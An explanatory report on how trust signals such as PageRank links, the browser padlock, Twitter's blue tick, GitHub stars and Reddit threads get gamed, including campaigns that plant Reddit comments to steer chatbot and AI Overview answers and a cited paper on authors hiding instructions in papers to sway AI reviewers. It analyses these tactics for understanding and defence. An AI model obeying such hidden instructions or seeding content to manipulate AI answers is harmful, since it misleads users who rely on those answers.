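Under the standard rule for income, people received more money for outgoing calls and incoming texts and lost money for outgoing texts. The robust rule kept most of the weight on calls, cut the deduction for outgoing texts by almost three-quarters, and replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are a little harder to manipulate.

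The researchers measured how far each week's payment was from the one the person's real characteristics called for. Across all the characteristics they tried to predict, the typical errors (root mean squared errors) were:

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased the error by 23%. If a platform had switched to the robust rule when it published the formula, the error would have increased by only 9.3%. When people could see the formula, the robust rule's advantage of 51 cents was statistically significant for all characteristics together, but not for income alone.

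These results need some caution. The errors were about as large as the average weekly payment, because phone use predicted the characteristics poorly to begin with, explaining less than 3% of the variation in income. The appendix repeats the comparison without participants who had earlier been paid to change one of the behaviours in the formula. The robust rule still did better, but the standard rule's error was now higher with the formula hidden ($5.12) than with it shown ($4.68). The $5.12 figure is imprecise in this smaller group, so the evidence for the ranking of the two rules is stronger than the evidence for the 23% figure.

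Few companies could run such an experiment before choosing each signal. Björkegren and colleagues therefore asked 171 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The correlation between the costs implied by their answers and the measured costs was only 0.30. Even so, robust rules built from these guesses reduced the predicted error for income by most of the amount that rules built from measured costs would have. The guesses made almost no difference for intelligence, the other characteristic the researchers tried to predict.

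Another shortcut is to drop the signals that are easiest to manipulate. In the researchers' simulations, this made the rules harder to game but sometimes less accurate, because an easily manipulated signal can still contain useful information.

### When the result weakens or reverses

Frankel and Kartik's argument depends on people gaming to different degrees. If all sellers had the same γ, every rating would rise by the same amount, and the platform could subtract that amount through β₀. The variance of γ would be zero, and full trust would be the best rule again. The ranking would be as accurate as before, though sellers would still waste money and readers on a site like Reddit would still have to sort through planted comments. In practice, γ differs widely between an honest small firm and a company that hires an agency to plant mentions.

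Even when everyone games a signal equally, the gaming can destroy information if the signal has an upper limit. Frankel and Kartik give the example of test scores. Similarly, enough fake reviews would push both good and mediocre products to the top of a five-star scale, and subtracting the same amount from every rating would not separate them.

Manipulation can also be informative. If the sellers of good products find gaming easier or have more to gain from it, a manipulated signal still indicates quality. In a simulation in the appendix by Björkegren and colleagues, manipulation makes even the standard rule more accurate for this reason. A platform may also value the ability to game the signal. For example, a college might want students who are good at preparing for tests. Frankel and Kartik show that if the college values this skill enough, it should rely on test scores more than the fixed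 point recommends.

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* describes an opposite case, in which gaming reveals low quality. It models authors who hide instructions in their papers to sway AI reviewers. If the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with weak papers take the risk, so a detected attempt is evidence that the paper is weak. Catching a brand astroturfing could likewise be evidence that its product is poor, but only if makers of good products don't astroturf.

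A platform can also distrust a source too much. *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* reports experiments in which managers based decisions on market prices that might have been manipulated. The managers made too little use of the prices when there were manipulators, and suspicion led to worse decisions even when there were none. In the worked example above, a weight of 0.3 gives a loss of 0.498, which is worse than the 0.450 from a weight of 0.8. A platform that sharply cuts a source's weight after a scandal can therefore get less accurate results than if it had left a fairly high weight unchanged.

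Competition makes it hard to stick to the better rule. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underused credit data would be at a disadvantage to its rivals, so they expect a competitive market to end up at the fixed point. AI search probably has a similar problem. A company that gave Reddit less weight than its current data justify would give slightly worse answers today, and sellers would keep planting comments to influence its competitors' answers. A firm as dominant as Google is in search can more easily commit to the better rule, because sellers adapt to its rules in particular.

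The model also treats genuine content as fixed. If planted comments drive honest contributors away, the source gets worse in a way the loss formula leaves out. Cutting the source's weight later may not bring those contributors back.

### What a model of speed would need

None of these models includes the time sellers take to adapt. Sellers adapt completely before the platform measures the result, so the models can be used to calculate the eventual damage but not when it will occur. The Kenyan experiment comes closest to measuring speed. Participants saw the formula on a Wednesday at the earliest and had until the following Tuesday to act on it. In that time, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction the formula rewarded, though many of the estimates were imprecise. Conditions were close to ideal for quick gaming because participants could see the formula on the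 screen and payment was only a few days away.

Whether anyone bothers to game a source depends on the reward and on the effort and expense required. Frankel and Kartik combine these in m, but a model of speed would have to separate them because they can change at different times. The reward for planting a Reddit comment rose when Google and the chatbots began to favour the site, whereas the effort and expense depend on things like the price of old accounts and the vigilance of moderators. Some of the effort also comes before any reward, such as the months it takes to build up a credible account.

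A rule is also harder to game when it is hidden. When participants in Kenya knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners, they tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the formula rewarded. Across all the hidden formulas, only 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction. But secrecy may only delay a determined attacker. Björkegren and colleagues cite a 2015 Bloomberg report about a fraudster who tested a phone-based lender with 30 SIM cards for several months until he worked out its rule, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

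How long he needed depended on how quickly the lender answered his applications, so the model would also need to include the delay in feedback. That delay is short for comments aimed at live retrieval and much longer for text aimed at pretraining, where the writer may not be able to tell whether the text made a difference even after the next model is released. Platforms face a delay too, and Björkegren and colleagues remark that a social media company may need years to learn that foreign actors have gamed its ranking.

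A small change to the worked example shows why speed matters for the choice of weight. Suppose gaming has so far reached only a fraction *s* of the level that sellers will eventually choose. The loss is then

(1 − β)² + *s*²β⁴

With full trust this is *s*², which starts at zero. With the committed weight of 0.59 it starts at 0.168, because the platform is discounting good information before anyone has gamed it. Full trust is better until *s* reaches about 0.44. To take two invented rates, *s* would reach that level in five to six months if sellers closed 10% of the remaining gap each month, and in less than one month if they closed half of it each month. A platform that knew the real rate could trust a new source fully at first and reduce the weight before gaming made full trust the worse choice.

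## How fast earlier signals of trust were gamed

Four older signals of trust give some idea of how fast gaming spreads: links between web pages, the padlock in a browser's address bar, Twitter's blue tick, and stars on the software site GitHub. For links and stars, the natural point to start measuring is when they began to matter. People had trusted the padlock and the tick for years before each suddenly became cheap to get, so for these it makes more sense to start from the fall in price.

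### Links between web pages

Google's founders treated a link as a recommendation. In the method described in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a page's rank comes from the pages that link to it, each of which divides its own rank equally among all the pages it links to. The founders were not very worried about manipulation, because a page could rise only by convincing an important page, or many unimportant ones, to link to it. They recognized that somebody might buy links on important sites, but this seemed under control to them because it cost money.

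The many unimportant pages turned out to be a weak point. In the standard form of the formula, a page that nobody links to still has a small rank of (1 − d)/N, where N is the number of pages on the web and d, usually 0.85, is the fraction of its rank that a page passes on. If somebody creates k such pages and links each of them only to one target, the target's rank becomes

(1 + dk) × (1 − d)/N

A hundred worthless pages therefore give the target 86 times the rank of a page without links. That is still far below a famous site, but the pages cost next to nothing. (Methods that spread trust only from hand-picked sites try to close this gap.)

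A link farm is a group of sites that link to one another to raise their rankings. Marketers built the first ones in 1999, a year after the PageRank paper, but their target was Inktomi, not Google. Inktomi supplied search results to Yahoo and dropped pages with few incoming links. Marketers later adapted the farms to Google.

PageRank itself was clearly being traded by 2002. SearchKing, a company in Oklahoma City, had started a network that sold text advertisements on other people's sites, priced by each site's PageRank. Buyers could check any page's score, from 1 to 10, with a free download from Google, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. SearchKing's chief executive said that the company's own score fell from seven to four within 30 days of the network's launch, according to *Search Engine Marketer, Ad Network Sues Google*. The company sued Google and lost. Google's founders had been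 right that links on important sites would cost money, but buyers still paid when a link brought in more than it cost.

Outsiders who wanted a link on a well-known page had previously needed to persuade or pay its owner. Blog comment forms let anyone add a link, and a program could fill in thousands of forms. By January 2005, comment spam was bad enough that Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's MSN agreed on a joint response with the blog-software company Six Apart, as Hicks reported in *Search Engines, Bloggers Team to Fight Spam* (2005). Google announced in *Preventing comment spam* (2005) that links tagged "nofollow" would no longer earn any credit in its rankings. Blog software could add the tag automatically to every link in a comment.

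The nofollow tag removed the reward for comment spam but did not make it harder to post. Willison (2005), in *rel=“nofollow”*, was optimistic but relayed fellow blogger Mark Pilgrim's prediction that spammers would carry on in the hope of hitting an unprotected site. Pilgrim was right. When Google closed the comments on its own blog for webmasters in 2019, it said that most of them had been off-topic or spam, according to Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn’t save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*. Posting another comment takes so little effort that it is hardly worth a spammer's time to check whether a blog uses the tag.

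Wikipedia's volunteers argued about whether to use nofollow at all. The Signpost's *Wikipedia ponders joining search engines in fight against spam* (2005) records that programmers quickly built the feature and that discussion moved on to applying it selectively. The English Wikipedia did not apply nofollow to all its external links until January 2007, two years after Google offered it.

Google went on using links, and in April 2012 it released Penguin, a ranking change aimed at sites that had bought or manufactured them. *Buying Reddit To Win AI Citations Is The New Link Farm*, a June 2026 opinion piece in Search Engine Journal, cites Penguin as a warning to companies that plant comments on Reddit. It says bought links worked "for a few years" before the sites relying on them collapsed. The dates suggest they worked for longer, since Penguin came ten years after SearchKing's network. Google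 was already changing its algorithm to defeat link farms in 2002, and by 2011 there was a research literature on the subject, which Castillo and Davison surveyed in *Adversarial Web Search*. SearchKing, which advertised openly, lost its score within a month, but more discreet buyers could go on for years.

The first well-documented trade in PageRank appeared about four years after 1998, and link spam was common within seven years. Like most measured lags, both figures are upper limits.

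### The browser padlock

A padlock in the address bar means that the browser and the site encrypt what they send each other and that the site has a certificate for its web address, but not that the site's owner is honest. In a 2017 survey by PhishLabs, a security company, 80% of consumers believed that a site with a green padlock was secure or legitimate, according to NetSec.news' *Rise in HTTPS Phishing Websites Detected*. This belief helped phishers, who imitate banks and other services to steal passwords.

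Browsers have shown a padlock for encrypted (HTTPS) connections since the 1990s, but PhishLabs found hardly any padlocks on phishing sites when it began counting in 2015. That changed quickly, according to its later figures, many of them published by the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body.

| Period | Phishing sites using HTTPS |
|---|---|
| 2015 | under 1% |
| Third quarter of 2016 | 3 to 5% |
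| Second quarter of 2017 | about 13% |
| Third quarter of 2017 | almost 25% |
| First quarter of 2018 | 35% |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 49% |
| First quarter of 2019 | 58% |
| End of 2019 | 74% |
| Third quarter of 2020 | 80% |

The share of phishing sites with SSL certificates in 2016 is uncertain because accounts of PhishLabs' data disagree. PhishLabs' Crane Hassold put it at under 3% in iGuRu's *HTTPS*, while Anderson's *49% of All Phishing Sites Have SSL Certificates and Display Green Padlock* gives about 5%. The figure for the second quarter of 2017 is inferred from Hassold's remark that the share had almost doubled by the third quarter. The third-quarter figure is well supported, since NetSec.news reports that PhishLabs analysed 54,631 phishing sites to get it.

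The obvious explanation for the spread of padlocks among phishing sites is that certificates became free. Site owners once usually had to buy a certificate and install it by hand, which was a nuisance for a phisher whose site might last only a few days. In December 2015 the non-profit Let's Encrypt opened its free, automated certificate service to the public. Less than two years later almost a quarter of phishing sites had a padlock, and within three years about half did.

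Two other developments complicate this. In roughly half of all cases, phishers broke into somebody else's site instead of registering their own. As honest owners switched to HTTPS, more phishing pages on hacked sites had a padlock without any effort by the phisher. And in January 2017 Google's Chrome browser began marking unencrypted pages that asked for passwords as "Not secure", which gave phishers a reason to want HTTPS even if nobody looked at the padlock. PhishLabs lists both appearing legitimate and avoiding browser warnings as motives, and the data cannot separate them.

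The general spread of HTTPS doesn't fully explain its use on phishing sites, however, because phishing sites overtook the rest of the web in adopting it. APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the third quarter of 2020 puts HTTPS at 80% of phishing sites and 66.8% of websites generally. On those figures, phishing sites were 1.2 times as likely as websites generally to have a padlock and only 0.6 times as likely to lack one. The encryption still worked as designed, but a padlock was no longer a sign that a site was honest and was even weak evidence that it wasn't.

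### Twitter's blue tick

Until November 2022, a blue tick on Twitter meant that the company had checked who was behind an account. It gave ticks to government bodies, companies, celebrities and journalists to prevent impersonation. An impostor who wanted a tick had to deceive Twitter's staff or take over an account that already had a tick. Two weeks after Elon Musk took control, Twitter began giving the tick to anyone with a phone, a credit card and $8 a month (Associated Press, 2022).

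The subscription went on sale on Wednesday, 9 November. Latin Post's *Pharma Giant Eli Lilly Loses Billions Due to Elon Musk’s Twitter Blue* (2022) says that pranksters had been posing as brands and celebrities since the launch. In the best-known case, a little after 1:30 pm Eastern time on Thursday, an account with the name and logo of the drug company Eli Lilly posted that insulin was now free. Patsnap Synapse's *Elon Musk's pay-for-play Twitter sows chaos* (2022) says that dozens of politicians, celebrities and brands were targets that day.

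Paid and earned ticks looked the same in a post, and according to Snopes, a reader had to click on the tick to learn which kind it was. The new ticks therefore immediately benefited from the reputation of the old ones. Fortune (2022) reported that the real Eli Lilly apologised for the fake account's message. According to the Press Herald, the fake account was still active five hours later, and Twitter suspended it late on Thursday night. On Friday, less than 48 hours after the launch, Twitter stopped accepting new subscribers "to help address impersonation issues", in the words of an internal note.

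These dates are the most precise of the four cases because the posts had public time stamps and the pranksters wanted people to notice. Someone who bought a tick to commit fraud would have had good reason to hide it, so there is little evidence of how soon the fraud began.

The timing of the impersonation is clearer than its effect on Eli Lilly's share price. The shares fell 4.37% on Friday, a loss of more than $15 billion in market value that Latin Post attributed to the impersonation. But the message had appeared more than two hours before trading closed on Thursday, so Friday's fall is weak evidence that the message caused it.

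### GitHub stars

Software developers use GitHub to publish and work on code in projects called repositories. Anyone with an account can give a repository a star to bookmark it or show approval. Developers look at star counts when choosing software to build on, and some investors look at them when judging start-ups.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched a public archive of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024, which contained 326 million stars. Their tool, StarScout, looks for two patterns:

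- An account gives one star and does almost nothing else on GitHub.
- A group of at least 50 accounts stars the same 10 or more repositories in step, so that each repository gets stars from at least half of the group within 30 days.

The second pattern is hard for star sellers to avoid, because they have to reuse accounts and deliver on time. It accounted for 4.93 million of the six million suspected fakes.

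Not every repository with fake stars had ordered them. He and colleagues believe sellers also star popular projects to make their accounts look normal, so they counted a repository as having run a campaign only if it got more than 50 fake stars in some month, these made up over half of that month's stars, and fake stars were more than 10% of its total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars. This smaller star count is the better estimate of how many stars somebody wanted for a particular project.

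Outsiders cannot prove that any single star is fake, so He and colleagues tested StarScout indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a known network that spread malicious software. By January 2025, about 90% of the repositories it had identified as having fake-star campaigns had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample. This is good evidence that StarScout finds abuse, though GitHub could have removed a repository for malicious code without knowing anything about its stars.

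Fake-star campaigns became more frequent from 2022 and surged in 2024. They peaked in July 2024, when 3,499 repositories had one, about a sixth of those that received at least 50 stars that month. Fake stars still made up under 2% of all stars over the whole period. Someone browsing newly popular projects could have come across many more of them than a developer comparing long-established ones.

Most campaigns seem to have promoted malware. The deleted repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency trading bots, and He and colleagues infer from similar repositories still online that most were traps for people who downloaded them. Five in six repositories with campaigns were active for less than ten days. Of the repositories still online that were examined, about a fifth were spam or phishing, and the next largest groups were AI and blockchain projects.

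In July 2024, He and colleagues used Google to find sellers who charged from 10 cents to about $2 per star. One offered to deliver 50 stars within hours for $6. Owners who didn't use a seller had to create accounts, trade stars with other developers or offer people gifts. The prices come from a single month, so they cannot show whether a price cut set off the surge.

Buying stars did little for projects that wanted real users. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was followed by about 0.07% more real stars in the next month, 0.03% more in the month after, and then slightly fewer than expected. A 1% increase in real stars was followed by 0.36% more real stars in the next month. These are correlations, and a careless owner might both buy stars and neglect the project. But they help explain why short-lived malware dominates the data, since it needs to look popular for only a few days.

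GitHub introduced stars in their present form in 2012. Hao He and colleagues cite earlier research that identified nearly 64,000 suspected fake accounts from 2015 to 2019, so the trade in fake stars is much older than the surge.

### Did the lags get shorter?

| Signal | Cost of a fake | Starting date | First documented gaming | Gaming common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web links | Almost nothing, with comment forms | PageRank, 1998 | About 4 years | At most 7 years |
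| Padlock | Nothing | Free certificates, December 2015 | Before the starting date | Less than 2 years |
| Blue tick | $8 a month | Paid ticks, November 2022 | About a day | About a day |
| GitHub stars | 10 cents to $2 each | Present form, 2012 | At most 7 years | About 12 years |

"Common" means something different in each row. For the padlock it means almost a quarter of phishing sites, and for stars a sixth of newly popular repositories, while for links and ticks it is based on reports of how bad the gaming had become. The table can therefore be used to compare days with years, but not four years with seven.

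The GitHub surge came last and took longest, so the lags did not simply shorten over time. The blue tick best fits the combination of cheap fakes, a public rule and an immediate reward, since anyone could read the terms and the tick took effect as soon as it appeared. PageRank was slower to game. In its early years, anyone who wanted a link on an important page had to pay or ask for it, and Google updated its index only about once a month, so buyers had to wait to find out whether a link had worked. Reddit seems to fall between the two, with complaints about spam eight months after Google announced its "hidden gems" change.

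GitHub stars were visible to everyone and easy to fake for years before fake-star campaigns became common, probably because few people had enough to gain from them. A project that buys stars to attract users gets little for its money, but a criminal who steals one cryptocurrency wallet can pay for many campaigns. If so, an easily faked signal may stay fairly reliable for a long time, then fail quickly once faking it becomes profitable. A platform that sees little gaming in the first year therefore can't conclude that the signal is safe.

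Cost looks like the best-supported of the three conditions. The padlock's rule was always public, and deceiving a visitor always brought an immediate reward, yet fewer than 1% of phishing sites had a padlock in 2015. The tick was scarce until it went on sale, and was widely abused within about a day. Even the evidence for cost is weaker than it looks, because Chrome's warnings arrived during the padlock's decline and the paid tick attracted people who wanted to ridicule the new policy.

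These four cases were chosen because their gaming became notorious, so they can't show how often signals fail. A fair estimate would start with a list of signals drawn up before anyone knew which had failed, including those that nobody bothered to fake.

### Signals that lasted longer

The padlock and the blue tick lasted as signals of trust while they were hard to get. The padlock was still rare on phishing sites about two decades after browsers introduced it, and Twitter's ticks were useful against impostors for 13 years. Both could be obtained dishonestly, but each required money, work or a decision by somebody else.

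Some of GitHub's other signals are more durable than stars. The accounts in fake campaigns rarely reported faults, proposed changes to code or wrote comments, all of which take more effort to fake convincingly. GitHub's list of trending projects also held up well. Only 78 of the 18,617 repositories with campaigns appear in an archive of the list that covers five programming languages. He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from developers who actually use the software. Most packages linked to the campaigns would have failed such a test, since about 70% had no other package depending on them. This fits the Kenyan experiment, where the hardest behaviour to change was the number of different people who texted a participant.

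Some of this resistance may only reflect a lack of demand. Buyers wanted stars because other people looked at them. If GitHub ranked projects by the number of packages that depend on them, sellers would have a reason to create fake packages.

A patient attacker can also earn a signal of trust that is hard to acquire. He et al. mention the attack on xz, a widely used compression tool. Somebody contributed to the project for more than two years, gained the maintainer's trust and then, in 2024, inserted a hidden way into other people's computers. The attacker had to do a good deal of useful work on the software to earn that reputation, which no star seller could have delivered within hours.

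## Reddit after Google and chatbots began to favour it

Reddit gained extra weight twice in about three years, first from Google's ranking changes in 2023 and then from chatbots that cited it heavily. Complaints about spam followed both times. Most of these events can be dated, but the dates when the extra weight began are less certain than the dates of the complaints.

### Google promotes forums

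Google had shown a forum box since September 2022, but Reddit was still a minor presence in product searches at the start of 2023. The search-marketing analyst Glen Allsopp (2023), in *Affiliate SEO*, counted which sites appeared in the first ten results for 10,000 searches such as "best electric toothbrush". Reddit ranked 235th in January and 160th in July. In October it ranked first, appearing in the first ten results for 6,699 searches, almost twice as many as the New York Times in second place. Allsopp was so surprised that he ran all 10,000 searches again. However, Reddit was the top result in only 17 searches, against 955 for the New York Times.

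Google confirmed its "hidden gems" change in November 2023, but its search liaison could not say offhand exactly when it had started, Search Engine Roundtable reported. Allsopp's counts suggest that Google added most of the extra weight between July and October. GSQi's *Beyond Reddit and Quora* guesses that the change came with the October core update, a broad revision of Google's ranking, because many forums surged then.

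The rise continued into 2024. Amsive's *Reddit's SEO Growth* (2024) cites the tracking company Sistrix, on whose index of Google visibility Reddit rose from 95.1 in July 2023 to 1,370 a year later. This moved Reddit from 68th to fifth among all sites in Google's US results.

Reddit was one of many forums that became more visible. Of the 97 forums that GSQi tracked, 88% more than doubled their visibility between August 2023 and August 2024, which supports Google's denial that it gave Reddit special treatment. Reddit's surge also began months before the two companies announced their partnership in February 2024, so the deal probably does not explain it.

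Search Engine Land's *Google Search ranking improvement aims to surface hidden gems* asked how Google could tell whether a poster was authentic. Google gave no details but implied that its systems look more at what is posted than at who posted it. If so, a covert seller mainly needs to write something that reads like first-hand experience. Later that month, Google's *New in structured data* (2023) announced support for labels that identify forum posts and their authors' profiles, to make its first-person search features more accurate and complete.

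Many of the threads that rose were old. For "how to potty train a boy", a five-year-old Reddit post by a deleted account climbed from 50th to second place, above the Mayo Clinic, which had been first a year earlier. Amsive also found a seven-year-old Reddit answer at the top of the results on whether Grammarly's paid version is worth buying. Old threads are useful to spammers because they already rank high in search results, and probably few of the original participants still watch them.

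### Spam in the threads that ranked

In a January 2024 video, Stewart Vickers, the marketer who taught YouTube viewers to comment on high-ranking Reddit pages, explained the opportunity by saying that Google had pushed down many good specialist sites while Reddit and LinkedIn were doing well. OMR's *"Parasite SEO" and AI deals are turning Reddit into a spam-infested mess* quotes him: "Google is simply pushing us in this direction."

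Lily Ray's complaint about forum spam appeared on 18 January. The examples she gave Confino included LinkedIn, Google Docs and Google Maps as well as Reddit.

Software sellers also offered to do the posting. 404 Media described ReplyGuy, a service that used AI to write comments mentioning a customer's product in Reddit conversations. The company told customers to think of the service as an investment, since people would keep finding a Reddit post long after it was published. Reddit had banned most of the accounts that ReplyGuy's creator showed as examples.

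Allsopp made the best attempt to measure the problem in February 2024, when he checked another 10,000 product searches for the "Discussions and forums" box. The box appeared in 7,702 searches (77%), and Reddit was in 7,509 of those boxes (97.5%), or 75% of all the searches. Some reports mistakenly apply the 97.5% to all product searches. Reddit had 14,263 of the links in the boxes (about 62%), Quora had 3,832, and all other sites combined had 4,989.

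Allsopp (2024) "never set out to discuss" the problem of spam. According to Search Engine Land's *Reddit shown excessively in Google product review search results, study finds*, he treated affiliate links in the comments as the sign of spam. More than half of the top-ranked Reddit threads he examined seemed to contain such links, and OMR puts the figure at 51%.

This is a rough measure. It counts a thread with one affiliate link in 200 comments the same as a thread that spammers have taken over, though an honest member may occasionally post such a link. It also misses paid praise without a link and may miss links that spammers disguise by sending readers through another page first. It covers only product searches, where there are commissions to earn, so it is weak evidence about Reddit as a whole.

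Reddit called the study "flawed and misleading". A spokesperson said that Allsopp's examples looked cherry-picked, that Google was sending people to Reddit because the reviews there were good, and that the extra traffic was not causing spam. Reddit also said that a detection method introduced in the third quarter of 2023 had helped it identify 2 million spam accounts.

Danny Goodwin, who wrote the Search Engine Land article, checked many of the threads himself and had more trouble finding one without spam than one with it. Reddit had sent him a thread about coffee makers to show that there was no problem, but the first comment he saw there linked twice to an entertainment site that earned affiliate commissions.

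OMR's example of a search for "best vpn" gives an idea of how much spammers can earn on Reddit. A VPN is a service that hides a user's location, and NordVPN, a leading provider, paid affiliates €14 to €43 for each new customer. Google ranked a Reddit thread second for that search, and the thread's most prominent comments were all affiliate spam. Sistrix estimated that Google sent the thread more than 6,000 visitors a month. If one visitor in a thousand bought through a particular comment, the spammer would earn about €84 to €258 a month from it until somebody removed the comment or the thread lost its ranking.

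### Writing for the chatbots

The second round has no clear starting date. In May 2024 Google extended AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, and OpenAI announced its agreement with Reddit. Good public figures on how often AI products cited Reddit first appeared in the autumn of 2025.

By October 2024 some Reddit users with nothing to sell were writing posts to influence AI systems. Gizmodo's *Redditors Are Trying to Poison Google’s AI to Keep Tourists Out* traces one such effort to a complaint that influencers had ruined a sandwich stall in London's Borough Market, where more than 200 people were now queuing. Members of r/london responded by praising Angus Steakhouse, a chain many locals look down on, hoping to send tourists there instead. At least five more threads followed within a few days. One commenter hoped that AI would learn from "the ringing endorsement that is this thread".

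According to the first reports, the praise appeared in Google's search results but not in AI Overviews. The episode was a joke with a practical aim, and it counts as gaming because the participants tried to use Reddit's weight to mislead people. It required no bought accounts or votes. A platform that looks for new or suspicious accounts would have trouble stopping a similar effort, because the posters can be ordinary members with years of genuine history.

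PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) says that a trade in placements aimed at AI answers has been developing since at least early 2025. Sitebulb's *Reddit Is No Longer Just a Nerd Forum* (2026) says that Andrew Shotland, a search consultant, barely mentioned Reddit in 2023, but that by 2025 it would have been among his ten most-used words. He hired a spam company and acquired a thousand fake accounts to test whether mentions on Reddit made a brand more visible in AI Overviews.

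### r/biohackers

The clearest case of commercial gaming aimed at chatbots comes from r/biohackers, which has about 830,000 members according to PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You*. One of its most popular topics is peptides, short chains of amino acids that people inject for purposes such as muscle and hair growth. Some are approved drugs, while others have been tested only on animals.

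The moderators didn't object to all marketing. One told 404 Media that brands had always recommended their products in comments and that members were free to try them. The moderator was worried about a more organised method, which PPC Land describes in detail. Somebody would post a broad, provocative question, such as whether vitamin D deserves the hype. Honest members would join in, and the popular thread would then be more likely to appear in AI answers. Accounts working for a brand would add favourable mentions where they looked natural.

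In this method, the thread becomes popular and believable mostly through honest members' replies, so its popularity is a poor sign that the product mentions are genuine. The accounts were also hard to recognise because some had first posted on unrelated subjects, which marketers call "warming up" an account, and others belonged to real people paid to post.

The moderators first tried Reddit's tools but found them inadequate against these campaigns. In late May 2026 they banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy and moved both topics to "megathreads", single threads that each hold a week's discussion. Companies could no longer start their own threads about peptides, but search engines and chatbots could still access threads from before the change.

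Safety was part of the reason. Teenagers were asking about compounds that might make them taller, and the moderators feared somebody would buy an unsafe product and get hurt. They also worried about removing honest posts by mistake, because they now identified covert marketing largely by recognising patterns.

Reddit replied that its safety teams use human review and automated tools to remove such content "at massive scale", and that it has more than two decades of experience doing so. The moderators' account is good evidence that covert promotion was common in their community. Their explanation of how companies choose questions is less certain, because they inferred an agency's plan from the posts they saw.

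### More communities complain in the summer of 2026

Other moderators described similar problems over the next few months. A subreddit for subscription software banned promotional posts in June after marketing campaigns flooded it, according to EMARKETER's summary of an August Wall Street Journal report.

Maya Adivi, the r/SkincareAddiction moderator who spoke to The Verge, had learned of an agency that boasted of having "hijacked" the community to promote an unknown Korean beauty brand and rank on Google. She removed the thread it had used. Moderators of the weight-loss subreddit r/loseit keep a list of brands they suspect of secret advertising and automatically filter out posts that mention them. The list includes makers of food-scanning apps and sellers of weight-loss drugs. One r/loseit moderator says covert advertisers give themselves away by using exact product names and search keywords,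 whereas ordinary people may not even mention the brand of their new watch.

One Reddit member warned r/BuyItForLife, a community about durable products, that advertising bots were trying to skew Google and AI results. The rules of r/FoodNYC specifically mention brands that comment on old posts, as one would expect if companies were looking for threads that already rank well in search results.

Companies can also come under suspicion before anyone has caught them doing anything wrong. The jeweller Brilliant Earth advertised for a "Reddit strategy manager", and moderators of r/jewelry warned members to watch for marketing disguised as positive posts. The listing asked for someone who would answer questions about the company "with authenticity and transparency". The moderators had some reason to be wary, because the job also included building relationships with moderators and helping guide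 discussions in subreddits the company does not run.

The gaming of Reddit may also hurt honest small companies. Adivi says lesser-known brands are often the worst offenders, which has made her more suspicious of all of them. She wonders whether a small skincare brand could still become popular through Reddit on its merits, as some used to.

### What sellers can buy

Just Reddit Agency, whose prices EMARKETER published, charges roughly $25 to $70 per mention. That is far more than the price of a GitHub star, but a convincing comment takes more work than a click. A mention may still be cheap for the buyer, since a company willing to pay an affiliate €43 for a new customer would recover the cost by gaining just one or two customers.

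OMR also found sellers offering old accounts, upvotes, and services that hide one person's control of several accounts, each sold separately. 404 Media found a company called RedRover that advertises "an army of agents" that publishes blog content and Reddit posts to improve its clients' positions in search engines and AI answers.

Shanzila Ahmed runs ReachLLM, a start-up that helps brands get cited by AI. In The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, she says ChatGPT cited some of her agency's posts within a day and that Reddit has since removed some of the same posts. She keeps publishing so that chatbots always have something new to cite. If the removed posts cost little to replace, deleting them slows the agency down but doesn't make it unprofitable.

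Some of Ahmed's clients in specialised industries have also been cited after setting up and moderating their own subreddits. That may work less well on Google. Allsopp (2026) found in *Reddit Appears in 83.9% of Google’s Discussions and Forums Results* that the 100 subreddits shown most often in the forum box were 16 years old on average, and the youngest was eight. A company that wants to appear in the most visible subreddits there has to join a community that someone else built.

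Nobody outside the AI companies knows how well any of these services work. Agencies have a reason to advertise their successes and keep quiet about failures. Adivi, who has worked in marketing, says nobody knows exactly how to get into AI answers but "everyone tells you how important Reddit is". Reddit's communications chief, Adam Collins, warned in Axios that brands trying to "hack" their way into AI products through Reddit could annoy customers and might gain no benefit elsewhere.

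### How long the gaming took

The first documented gaming of Google in this record is from January 2024, and gaming was common in product threads by February. The first case for chatbots is the steakhouse prank of October 2024. June 2026 is a reasonable date for when commercial gaming of chatbots became common, since two communities had by then restricted whole categories of posts because of it. The table shows the time elapsed from several possible starting dates.

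| Starting date | First documented gaming | Gaming common |
|---|---|---|
| Google announces "hidden gems", May 2023 | 8 months | 9 months |
| Reddit's visibility begins to surge, July 2023 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Reddit leads product searches, October 2023 | 3 months | 4 months |
| Google confirms full launch, November 2023 | 2 months | 3 months |
| AI Overviews and the OpenAI agreement, May 2024 | 5 months | 25 months |
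| Public data show heavy AI citation, October 2025 | Before the starting date | 8 months |

For Google, the lag is best measured from July and October, when Reddit gained the extra weight. Gaming was first documented three to six months after those dates and was common after four to seven months. The lag measured from November is too short, because Google said it was confirming something that had been live for months.

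The lag for chatbots looks longer, but probably in part because the manipulation is harder to detect. Anyone who looks for an affiliate link in a comment can see it, whereas a favourable mention without a link may go unnoticed for months. Affiliates also had a working business that they could move to Reddit as soon as their own sites lost traffic. They could tell from their commissions whether a comment was working, while a brand that wants to appear in AI answers gets less certain feedback.

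Chatbots may also have picked up spam that was written for Google's users. Those that use a search engine to find pages could retrieve threads in which sellers had already planted comments, so there was no lag before that spam could reach them.

Google's search results still give people an incentive to game Reddit. Allsopp's 2026 study covered 145 million US search results of all kinds. The forum box appeared in 11.7% of them, and Reddit was in 87.8% of those boxes. The 11.7% cannot be compared with the 77% from 2024, which covered only product searches.

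### Did the extra weight cause the spam?

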